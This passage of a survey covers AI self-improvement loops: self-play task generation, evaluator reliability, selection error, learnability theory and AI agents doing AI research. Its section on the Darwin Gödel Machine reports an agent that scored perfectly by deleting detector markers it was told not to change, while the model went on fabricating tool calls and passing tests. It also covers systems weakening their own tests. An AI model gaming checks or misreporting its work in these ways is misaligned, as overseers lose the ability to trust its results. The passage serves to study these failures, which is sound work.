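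Archives of earlier agents avoid some of this by storing variety outside the model. New variety can also come from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on worked solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k* they tried. A self-training loop on its own has no such teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. If easier problems teach the model enough to solve hard ones occasionally, reinforcement learning can then improve the model further on the hard ones. This requires a source of problems of the right difficulty.

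## Can a system that invents its own tasks keep improving?

A system that writes its own tasks can keep learning after it has mastered any fixed set, and several language models have improved this way without human-written questions. Most of the runs described here were short. The longest lasted more than 200 rounds and kept making progress, but it worked towards a fixed list of theorems, and a program checked every proof. In another experiment, where the model also had to supply the answers to its own questions, the gains reversed in the fourth round.

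### When a task stops teaching

A model can learn from a task through reinforcement learning only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If it solves the task with probability *p*, the variance (spread) of the outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*). The table gives this variance and the chance that eight attempts include at least one success and one failure.

| Chance of success | Spread | Chance that eight attempts are mixed |
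|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 95% or 5% | 0.048 | 34% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.010 | 8% |

Training therefore uses up a fixed set of tasks. The model's success rate rises towards 100% on the tasks it can learn from and stays at 0% on the tasks it never solves, so after a while few are left in between. A system that invents tasks can keep adding new ones that the model solves about half the time.

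*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses a result from learning theory to support aiming for problems the model solves 50% of the time. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the distance between the current model and the best one that training could reach is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/2β², where β is a setting of the training method. This value is highest when *p* is 50%, but it is only a lower bound. It is zero for a problem the model never solves, even though the model might learn a lot from that problem with some initial help.

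A wide spread doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn, either. If the task is to guess a coin toss, *p* stays at 0.5 and the spread stays at its maximum forever, so success rates alone can't distinguish this task from a good one.

### What AlphaZero had

The best-known success of self-play is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. It started from random moves, knowing only the rules, and learned to beat the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead and find better moves. AlphaZero played games against itself this way. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search found and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger.

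Three things kept AlphaZero improving through self-play. The rules were exact, so every game it played was valid. The rules also determined the winner, so the evaluator made no mistakes. And the opponent improved whenever AlphaZero did, which kept the games close without anyone having to choose a difficulty.

Most other subjects lack at least two of these. No rulebook separates a sensible mathematics question from a badly posed one, and nothing settles whether an essay or research plan is good. Programming and formal proof come closest, because a computer can run the program or check the proof. Even there, the tasks don't get harder by themselves as the solver improves, so something has to write harder ones.

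A single game limits what self-play can learn, although *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says that self-play has no limit in principle. Perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, and chess also has a fixed result under perfect play, though nobody knows what it is. AlphaZero could get closer to perfect chess indefinitely without ever inventing a different game.

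### Evolving the tasks

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the tasks as well as the agents. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its tasks are obstacle courses. The system keeps a set of courses, each paired with an agent that trains on it. From time to time it makes altered copies of the courses, discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the current agents, and favours those least like earlier courses. It also tests agents on one another's courses and replaces a course's agent if another does better.

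These transfers matter because an agent can get stuck in a poor way of walking that more practice on the same course won't fix. An agent from a different course may have learned a better way to walk. Wang and colleagues found that POET solved courses that an agent couldn't solve when trained directly on them from scratch.

The enhanced version, from 2020, redefined a new course as one that changes how the agents rank, so looking different is not enough. Wang and colleagues also gave the system a more flexible way to generate terrain, since the original could only vary a few kinds of obstacle. They measured continuing novelty by counting the courses that were new and suitably difficult when created and that some agent later solved. The original POET's count levelled off, while the enhanced version's was still rising when the run ended. This is good evidence of continued invention within a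 narrow setting, since the simulator and the two-legged body stayed the same throughout.

Related work picks tasks by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. This rules out the coin toss and impossible tasks, because no agent could do better on them and the regret is zero. In practice the system has to estimate the best possible score, which is hard for a new task. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which uses estimated regret to choose opponents and environments together. Over training, its laser-tag arenas gained more walls and its racetracks gained more sharp turns.

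### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. One model both sets the tasks and solves them, and every task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program give a certain output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs.

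In each round, the model looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes different ones. For the first two kinds of task, it writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter supplies the output. The interpreter also rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts the tasks, the interpreter checks its answers, and training updates the model on both writing and solving tasks. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

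As task-setter, the model earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty. To be more exact, with eight attempts per task the average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

which is highest when *p* is about 0.26. The task-setter does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four.

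A model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had specialised for programming improved its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model seemed to level off at around 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

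The gains were real, but they don't show that the models went beyond what ordinary training can do. Self-play raised the general-purpose model with 7 billion weights from 39.8 to 46.8 without human-written tasks, which is impressive, but Alibaba's own assistant version of the same model scored 46.7.

Most of that gain also didn't depend on training the task-setter. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for tasks, the score still reached 45.4. The task-setter still changed somewhat, because it shares its weights with the solver. Removing the earlier tasks from the prompt did more harm, lowering the score to 43.8, perhaps because the new tasks were less varied.

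### R-Zero and its falling labels

R-Zero does without the interpreter. It starts with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. **Train the challenger.** The solver answers each new question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. The challenger earns most when half the answers match the label, and loses reward for repeating itself.
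2. **Write questions.** The trained challenger writes 8,000 questions.
3. **Filter them.** The system keeps a question if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the label.
4. **Train the solver.** The solver earns a reward for each answer that matches the label.

The table shows the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks and the accuracy of the labels, which two stronger models judged. The scores for the model with 8 billion weights come from the *R-Zero* project page.

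| Round | Score, 4 billion weights | Score, 8 billion weights | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | 49.2 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | – | 42% |

The smaller model gained 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.7 in the third, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. Part of the first gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, as in Song and colleagues' experiments. Questions from an untrained challenger were also enough to raise the smaller model's score by about 2 points and the larger model's by nearly 3.

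The challenger learned to write harder questions. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right, but only 47% of the third's. However, the solver's most common answer to each question is treated as the correct one. The challenger is rewarded most for questions that split the solver's answers, and the most common answer is least reliable on those questions. This trade-off didn't arise for AlphaZero, because a close game of chess has as clear a result as a one-sided one.

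Huang, Yu and colleagues don't blame the reversal entirely on the labels, because there was no single level of label accuracy at which models started to decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked in the first round, with about 71% of its labels correct, while the one with 4 billion kept improving until only 49% were. The labels were also still more accurate than the solver's own answers. In the third round, GPT-4o judged 63% of them correct, while the solver from the round before got only 45% of the same questions right. The researchers suggest that the model may also have lost variety from training only on its own output.

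Using one model as both challenger and solver gave worse results. Its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and its labels were less accurate from the start. Two copies of a model still have a lot in common, so separating the roles probably reduces the errors they share without eliminating them.

This kind of failure can happen even when the system doesn't invent its own questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studies the simpler case of using majority votes as the reward. Performance improved early on, then collapsed suddenly with prolonged training.

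### Keeping bad tasks out

Both systems filter their tasks before training on them, and the filter may matter more than the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Survive or Collapse*, using tasks like those in Absolute Zero, where the model predicts what a Python program will print. They varied whether the solver's reward came from the true output or from agreement among its own 16 answers, and whether the system rejected programs that crashed or gave inconsistent outputs.

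The model started at about 14% accuracy. All three runs with the filter reached between 67% and 71%, including two that rewarded agreement. All four runs without it ended below 1%, even when the reward came from running the program. The task-setter had filled the training set with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so they had no stable answer to learn.

Under the agreement reward, the unfiltered runs failed in another way, with the solver learning to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. This earned the full reward and left no differing answers to compare. It happened even faster when the task-setter's own reward depended on true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a task-setter writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer.

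A second experiment used a tiny language in which every program outputs exactly one whole number. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting accuracy this time, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. So the filter doesn't always decide the outcome, although some of the paper's stronger statements suggest it does. The results show that checking the tasks can sometimes make up for not checking the answers, but not that a model can do without an outside check, because a filter that runs each program is itself one.

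When the filter let through just 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks held up until the filter let through a much larger share, so someone watching only test scores would have noticed the problem late. Pu and colleagues also report that even the stable runs stopped improving eventually, because the task-setter could invent only so many new problems.

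### Bringing in outside material

If the task-setter runs out of new tasks, it can draw on outside material. SPICE takes passages from a large collection of documents and has the model write questions about them, with answers based on the text. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), this makes the tasks more varied. Seeing the passage also helps the task-setter label the questions correctly. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine in a similar way. Its task-setter writes questions that take one or more searches to answer, and receives less reward for simple ones as the solver improves.

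*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* also proposes using a small amount of human data. The task-setter is given a few human-written examples each time it writes questions, and a filter selects questions of medium difficulty from both the human-written and invented ones. Human data seems to combine well with self-play in R-Zero too. A model trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on those problems alone.

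A loop that takes in new documents is no longer closed, so it can learn facts that weren't in the model. How much longer the gains last depends on how much new information the documents add and on whether the model can generate good questions about them.

OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gets its outside guidance from what language models have learned about human interests. The system keeps an archive of tasks for a simulated robot, including ones the robot failed. A language model reads some of these tasks, describes a new one in words, and writes code for the environment and for a test of success. In a separate call, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. The robot trains on the tasks that remain.

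Having the system judge which tasks are interesting addresses a weakness of measuring novelty with a formula. Moving a block by a centimetre creates a new environment, and this can be repeated endlessly, but most people would see that the task is the same. Because the tasks are written as code, the system can also describe far more than obstacle courses. But its idea of what is interesting still comes from human writing, and may be less useful for tasks unlike anything people have written about.

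### Do the gains last?

*MM-Zero* (2026) reports gains that had not levelled off after five rounds. Its model handles images as well as text, and its score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% over the first three rounds. Average accuracy kept rising over the next two, to 56.6%. But five rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would last, since R-Zero also kept improving until its fourth round.

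Bailey and colleagues ran a much longer experiment. They took 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and trained a solver with 7 billion weights for more than 200 rounds. In each round, a task-setter wrote a simpler, related statement for each one the solver hadn't yet proved. The solver tried each statement eight times. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored the new statements for relevance and clarity. The task-setter's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a statement had to do well on both to earn a high reward.

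After 200 rounds, the small prover had solved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion weights could prove with four attempts at each. By the end, it had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. This is the best evidence so far that invented tasks can keep improving a model beyond the point where training on a fixed set stops helping.

The controls show which parts mattered:

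- **No guide.** The task-setter began writing theorems with long, tangled conclusions. Over 80% of them took the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original statements. They were difficult but solvable, so they earned the difficulty reward, and the solver trained on more of them without proving more of the theorems that mattered.
- **Frozen task-setter.** The solver soon mastered everything it wrote. The result was worse than with a trained task-setter, with or without the guide, but still better than ordinary reinforcement learning.
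- **No guide and no target theorems.** The task-setter wrote plenty of hard problems, and the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The solver's training method mattered too. With one popular method, the solver's answers lost their variety, and its success rate on most problems moved to 0 or 1. The task-setter then earned almost no reward and stopped learning. Varied answers and a supply of useful tasks therefore depend on each other.

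The guide made less difference than the tangled theorems might suggest. Bailey and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the cumulative share of theorems proved and estimated ceilings of 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. Dropping half the data at random moved the estimates by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point difference is probably real, though it is only slightly larger than that variation. An S-shaped curve always has a ceiling, so the fit can't show whether one exists. The cumulative share can't fall, so its rise alone doesn't show that the solver improved, but the solver's success rate in each round also rose steadily.

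People directed the system more than the word "self-play" suggests. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run, in which they read the invented theorems, looked for faults and told the guide to give lower scores to theorems that had them. The guide then stayed frozen, and they expect it would have to learn too before the method could solve the hardest problems.

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the guide's judgement with a calculation. It rewards a task if training on it would push the solver's weights in a direction that also helps with a set of reference problems. In programming, this did better than Absolute Zero's method. In Lean, the references were the solver's own earlier proofs, which were also in the task-setter's prompt, and the task-setter learned to copy them. Giving extra weight to novelty reduced the copying. With that change, the system covered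 as many theorems in 150 rounds as one that rewarded difficulty alone, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. The saving is useful, but it doesn't show that the gains would last longer.

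## What happens when the evaluator stays the same?

A self-improvement loop eventually gets as much as it can from a fixed evaluator. The system may reach the top of the scale, or the loop may find changes that raise the score without improving anything else. Even before that, luck inflates the score of whichever version ranks first. A system that can change its own evaluator need never reach the top of the scale, but it can also make the test easier. The best responses to this problem so far keep some measurement that the system can't tamper with.

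### A ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far a loop can trust them. The table runs from the most reliable to the least.

| Evaluator | Examples | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | Proof checkers, type systems | Valid proofs of pointless theorems |
| Running the work | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong programs that pass the tests |
| Trained judge | Reward models, language models that grade answers | Mistakes the judge can't recognise, and answers that exploit its habits |
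| The model's opinion of itself | Confidence, agreement among its own answers | Any mistake the model makes confidently |

The less reliable evaluators cover more tasks. A model can give an opinion on an essay, but no proof checker can.

Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes from systems that use evaluators near the top. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The experiments in earlier sections mostly fit it. A theorem prover with a proof checker kept improving for 200 rounds, while R-Zero, which treated the model's most common answer as correct, got worse in its fourth round.

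The pattern may partly reflect which subjects researchers choose to study. Checkers that are easy to run make experiments faster, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this draws people to mathematics and programming, where language models are also strong. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a method they cite that improved a model's programming by training it on its own samples without a checker.

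A trained judge can score well on ordinary accuracy tests and still fail when a system optimises against it. Language models that grade answers agree with people about 80% of the time, but they tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to their own. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that a judge greatly overrates. The judge will look nearly perfect on a random sample, but a loop that picks the top-scoring answer out of 10,000 will almost always pick one with the phrase. Gao and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that as a system optimises harder against a trained judge, true quality rises, peaks and then falls.

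At the bottom of the ranking, *Mirror Loop* had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change per round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made the changes larger again. Less change can mean that an answer is finished, but the effect of the verification step suggests that these answers weren't.

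### How luck can look like progress

Even an accurate test misleads a loop that picks the highest of many scores. Suppose a loop produces 80 agents that are all equally good, each solving half of all tasks, and tests each one independently on 60 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an agent's score and its true ability, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 80 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring agent will therefore appear to solve about 66% of tasks, 16 points more than it really does. The table shows how this selection error, in percentage points, depends on the number of agents and tasks.

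| Agents | 60 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 80 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 11 | 7 |

In this example, the best score so far rises by about 10 points over the first ten agents and by only 6 more over the next 70. A loop that improves nothing can therefore produce the familiar curve of quick gains followed by a plateau.

Luck can also cause a real plateau. Suppose an agent that solves half of all tasks happens to score 40 out of 60. A new agent that solves 60% would beat that score only about 12% of the time, so a loop that compares new scores with the old record will usually reject it.

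The figures in the table are close to a worst case, because real agents are mostly edited copies of one another and take the same tests, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. Luck explains little of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, because eighty agents no better than the first would have produced a best score of about 33% on 60 tasks. Luck may explain more on Polyglot, where the best agent scored about 7 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 problems used in the search. That drop is only slightly more than one standard error. But the agents may also have adapted to those 50 problems, because they had read the logs of their failures on them.

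Zhang and colleagues used staged testing, which reduces the error by giving more tasks to the agents that look promising. If luck on the first 60 tasks adds 16 points to an agent's score, testing it on another 140 tasks reduces the inflation to about 5 points. Some inflation remains because the first 60 tasks still count toward the score.

Held-out tasks, which the loop never uses to choose between agents, remove the error from the winner's score and show whether the winner has adapted to particular tasks. But if a team picks the best of 80 agents by their held-out scores, the whole error comes back.

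### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Held-out tasks don't help when the scoring itself is flawed. Zhang and colleagues found this when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, which was to build an agent that didn't make up tool calls and their results. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it listed six passing tests that had never run.

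The agent's code added markers to the record of every real tool call. If the model produced those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call, and a detector flagged it. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding such imitation and, if they did, up to one more for using real tools in every model call.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but real solution, which included removing made-up results from the model's text. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes because it stopped writing the markers, which its instructions said not to change. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing, but the model kept making up tool calls.

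This is reward hacking, like Eurisko's heuristic that credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw more hacking when they didn't. But hiding the code wasn't enough, because the detector relied on markers that the agents could edit. New tasks wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the agent would have scored just as well on them.

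A score can also stop being useful without any tampering. In 2026, a system called A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds and several weeks, it changed the data and the training recipe, launched runs and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. Chen and colleagues report that its candidates began to set records on the system's own development score while their score on the outside target didn't change. They also cite work in which rewarding a model for giving consistent answers to questions about images made its answers more consistent, but the model produced them without using the images.

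### What a guarantee would require

An agent that can rewrite itself chooses among far more than 80 versions. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when limited data is enough to make that choice reliably. Their agent learns to label examples, and its edits to itself change the set of labeling rules it can choose from.

They measure a family's flexibility, or capacity, by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose the examples are points on a line and the labels are plus and minus. Rules with one cut-off can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points plus, minus, plus, so their VC dimension is 2. Polynomials of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times, so their VC dimension is *d* + 1.

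Now suppose the agent raises the degree by one whenever this improves its fit to 100 examples. By degree 99 it can fit them perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. In that case, each edit improved the fit, but the final rule predicts new labels no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues call a family of rules learnable if some number of examples is enough to get close to its best rule with high probability, whatever the source of the data. They prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if the combined set of all the rules the agent could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because a family with a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, but the combined set of infinitely many such families can still have an infinite VC dimension. The proof applies a textbook theorem to the combined set, so the new part is mainly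 the choice of what to measure.

The theorem assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source, so it would not cover a coding agent whose customers ask for different things each month. It also assumes a bounded error measure and does not account for computing time. Wang and colleagues analyse one kind of edit at a time, and an agent that makes several kinds needs a joint limit on all of them.

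They also propose a two-gate rule for accepting edits, which uses a separate set of validation examples:

1. **Validation.** The new rule's error on the validation examples must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. **Capacity.** The new family must stay inside a larger family, chosen before anyone looks at the validation examples, whose VC dimension is at most *K*.

Here ε is the most that chance is likely to shift the validation error of any rule in the larger family, and τ is the improvement the agent wants to guarantee. The acceptance test doubles ε because the old rule might look worse than it is while the new one looks better than it is. With *n* validation examples, ε is roughly √(*K*/*n*), ignoring a constant and a term for the desired confidence. If *K* is 100 and *n* is 10,000, ε is about 10 percentage points, so an edit has to cut the measured error by more than 20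 points. With a million examples, it has to cut the error by more than 2 points.

With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, so the edits must eventually stop. If the error starts at 30%, the best reachable rule has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 point, the agent can accept at most 20 edits. To improve further, it needs a higher capacity limit and usually more data to justify that limit.

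The theorem is about guarantees, and we can infer little from it about how well an agent will actually do. Without a capacity limit, no single number of examples is enough for every possible source of data, but the agent may still do well on the data it gets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often perform far better than such worst-case bounds predict. Polynomials of unlimited degree also satisfy a weaker guarantee from standard learning theory, in which the number of examples needed can depend on the rule being learned. When Wang and colleagues show an agent expanding its capacity without limit, they assume it gets a bonus for doing so.

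Real agents also meet the theorem's condition too easily for it to be much use. One megabyte of code is 8 million bits, so programs of that size have a VC dimension of at most 8 million. That is finite, but a useful guarantee would need many millions of test tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

### Gains on a scale with a top

The rule that total gains can't exceed the room below a fixed maximum is half of what Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the stationarity dichotomy. If quality starts at V₀ and can never exceed B, the gains from all rounds satisfy

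η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

so they must shrink towards zero. If every gain instead stays above some fixed amount *c*, quality eventually passes any limit.

In the proof, the gains add up to the current quality minus the starting quality, so a loop that starts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 can make at most 60 gains of 0.01. For the other half of the proof, T rounds add at least T × *c*, which grows without limit as T increases.

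"Stationarity" means that the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. The proof doesn't depend on that set, only on the limit on quality. An agent that keeps gaining new tools will still level off on a test scored out of 100. If quality has no maximum, a fixed set of changes doesn't force a plateau either. For example, a program that computes digits of π might be able to change itself in only one way, by extending its target by one digit. If quality is the number of correct digits, and time and memory are unlimited, its quality rises by one every round forever.

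So most of the result follows from the definitions. Their conclusion that a frozen model has an eventual ceiling does too, because they assume that such a ceiling exists. They describe the results as elementary and point out that their computer-checked proofs verify the algebra but not the assumptions.

The claim that an agent can expand what it can do by rewriting its scaffold needs evidence. One example is an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it later, which lets it accept fixes it couldn't check before. In this case, the agent can do more because its checking improved.

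Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that escaping the plateau requires a growing set of reachable changes, though growth alone may not be enough. Their inequality also requires that the evaluation be renewed, because a scale with a fixed top can't register improvement forever.

### Who changes the test?

A system with a fixed evaluator either improves beyond what the evaluator can measure or learns to raise its score without improving. Letting the system change the evaluator creates another problem, because the quickest way to a higher score may be to make the test easier. For example, a program that writes its own tests can pass all of them by writing tests that check nothing.

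The two-gate rule has the same problem. Its guarantee holds only if the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the capacity limit. Otherwise the agent may gain by weakening the gate. Another gate added to protect it would need the same protection, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

One alternative to a fixed evaluator is to train the evaluator alongside the system. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent versions of this idea from 2026. In one, CoSPlay, a model improves its code and the tests for that code together. In another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the standard for judging agents evolves along with the agents. Chen and colleagues leave open whether such designs prevent a model from confirming its own mistakes or only add another layer to the problem.

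If the evaluator shares the system's reward, it gains by making the test easier. If it is rewarded when the system fails, it gains by writing harder tests, but also by writing impossible or incorrect ones. R-Zero had a version of this problem, since its questions got harder while its answer labels became less accurate.

Cases with known answers can help keep a changing evaluator accurate. Before Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues trusted their own scoring program, they ran it on fixes they knew to be correct, and it rejected the fixes for 23 of 50 tasks. Five faults in the scorer caused these errors, and each would have counted against the model. A loop could test every new evaluator the same way, requiring it to accept known good work and reject known bad work. This check is limited because the known cases are usually older and easier than the work for which the loop needs a new evaluator.

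Adding more judges may not help much if they come from the same family of models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one family on 55 programming tasks, and on 42% of the tasks, most of the agents failed. The agents were fixing bugs, not judging fixes, but judges from one family probably share blind spots too.

Fresh hidden tests are a more conservative option. Lucky gains on an old test don't carry over to them, and the system can't have memorised the answers. But someone has to keep writing them at the right difficulty, and if the system does it, the dilemma returns. The missing markers also show that the evidence needs as much protection as the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system include a part it can't modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest.

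The best example of outside measurement is A-Evolve-Training. When its development score rose without any change in the outside result, the system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. It finished eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Chen and colleagues see this as the first sign from practice that a loop can escape a corrupted evaluator. But the system could detect the problem only because it had an outside result to compare with, so the case supports outside measurement more than it supports letting a system set its own standards.

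An outside score can't show that the goal itself is no longer worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues call this problem frame lock-in and point out that it can occur even in an accurate and honest loop. They propose a benchmark of deliberately outdated or badly specified goals that would score systems on whether they detect the problem. They think researchers could build it today, but nobody has.

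## Can AI agents do the research that improves AI?

AI agents can do nearly all the engineering in an AI research project, and they sometimes beat experts on tasks with a numerical score. They have done much worse on open questions. In one test, agents ran hundreds of experiments without help but gave up on their best ideas early, and experts rejected both papers the agents wrote. Yet an outside assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because its researchers use AI as an assistant.

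Research involves choosing a question, forming hypotheses, running experiments, judging the results and deciding when to change course. In most of the self-improvement loops covered so far, people choose the question and an automatic evaluator judges the results. The system forms hypotheses and runs experiments, which are the parts of research where AI agents have the best record.

### When a number measures success

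AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change and writes a function that scores the result. In each round, the system puts earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models propose edits. The system then runs and scores the edited programs and stores the promising ones in an archive.

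AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in the code that trains Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. The effect on total training time was small, as it usually is when only one component improves. If an operation takes 5% of the training time and becomes 25% faster, total training time falls by 1%. Even eliminating the operation would reduce the total by only 5%. To keep improving, the system needs a new target after each success, and people choose the targets.

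*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer cases in which agents beat people on measurable tasks. In one, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, about the size of GPT-2, and reported that they did better than its human baseline.

Wen and colleagues (2026) built AI agents, often called automated alignment researchers, that worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually score such methods by how much of a performance gap they close. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has closed three-quarters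 of the gap.

The agents reportedly scored higher than people in a limited comparison. But calculating the score requires the correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment represents, where the task is too hard for people to check. The agents therefore had a better evaluator than researchers would have in that situation.

Better models also seem to help people on measurable tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a pilot of this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot measured the gain from using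 a newer model rather than from using AI at all.

### A test on unpublished questions

AI agents are harder to test on open questions because no program can score the answers. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences instead. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

Acceptance is weak evidence, partly because reviewers often disagree. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

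Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent, which couldn't look up the answer because the papers were unpublished. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The Personas paper asked how the characters a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The TabPFN paper asked how to detect changes in the nature of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

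Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 in model credits, additional compute credits, a virtual machine and full web access. The agents had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
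| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Share of model credits spent | just over a third | about 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject", and 1 means "strong reject". Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable. Both reviewers said the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches to the problem, and both were impressed by the literature reviews. The agents also handled the engineering well. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, produced complete papers, and resolved every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors had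 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of them.

The problems began when the agents had to decide which ideas to keep. The Personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. After a quick test of one method gave some positive results, the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected its hypotheses one by one after small experiments, then committed to a negative result 40 hours earlier than planned.

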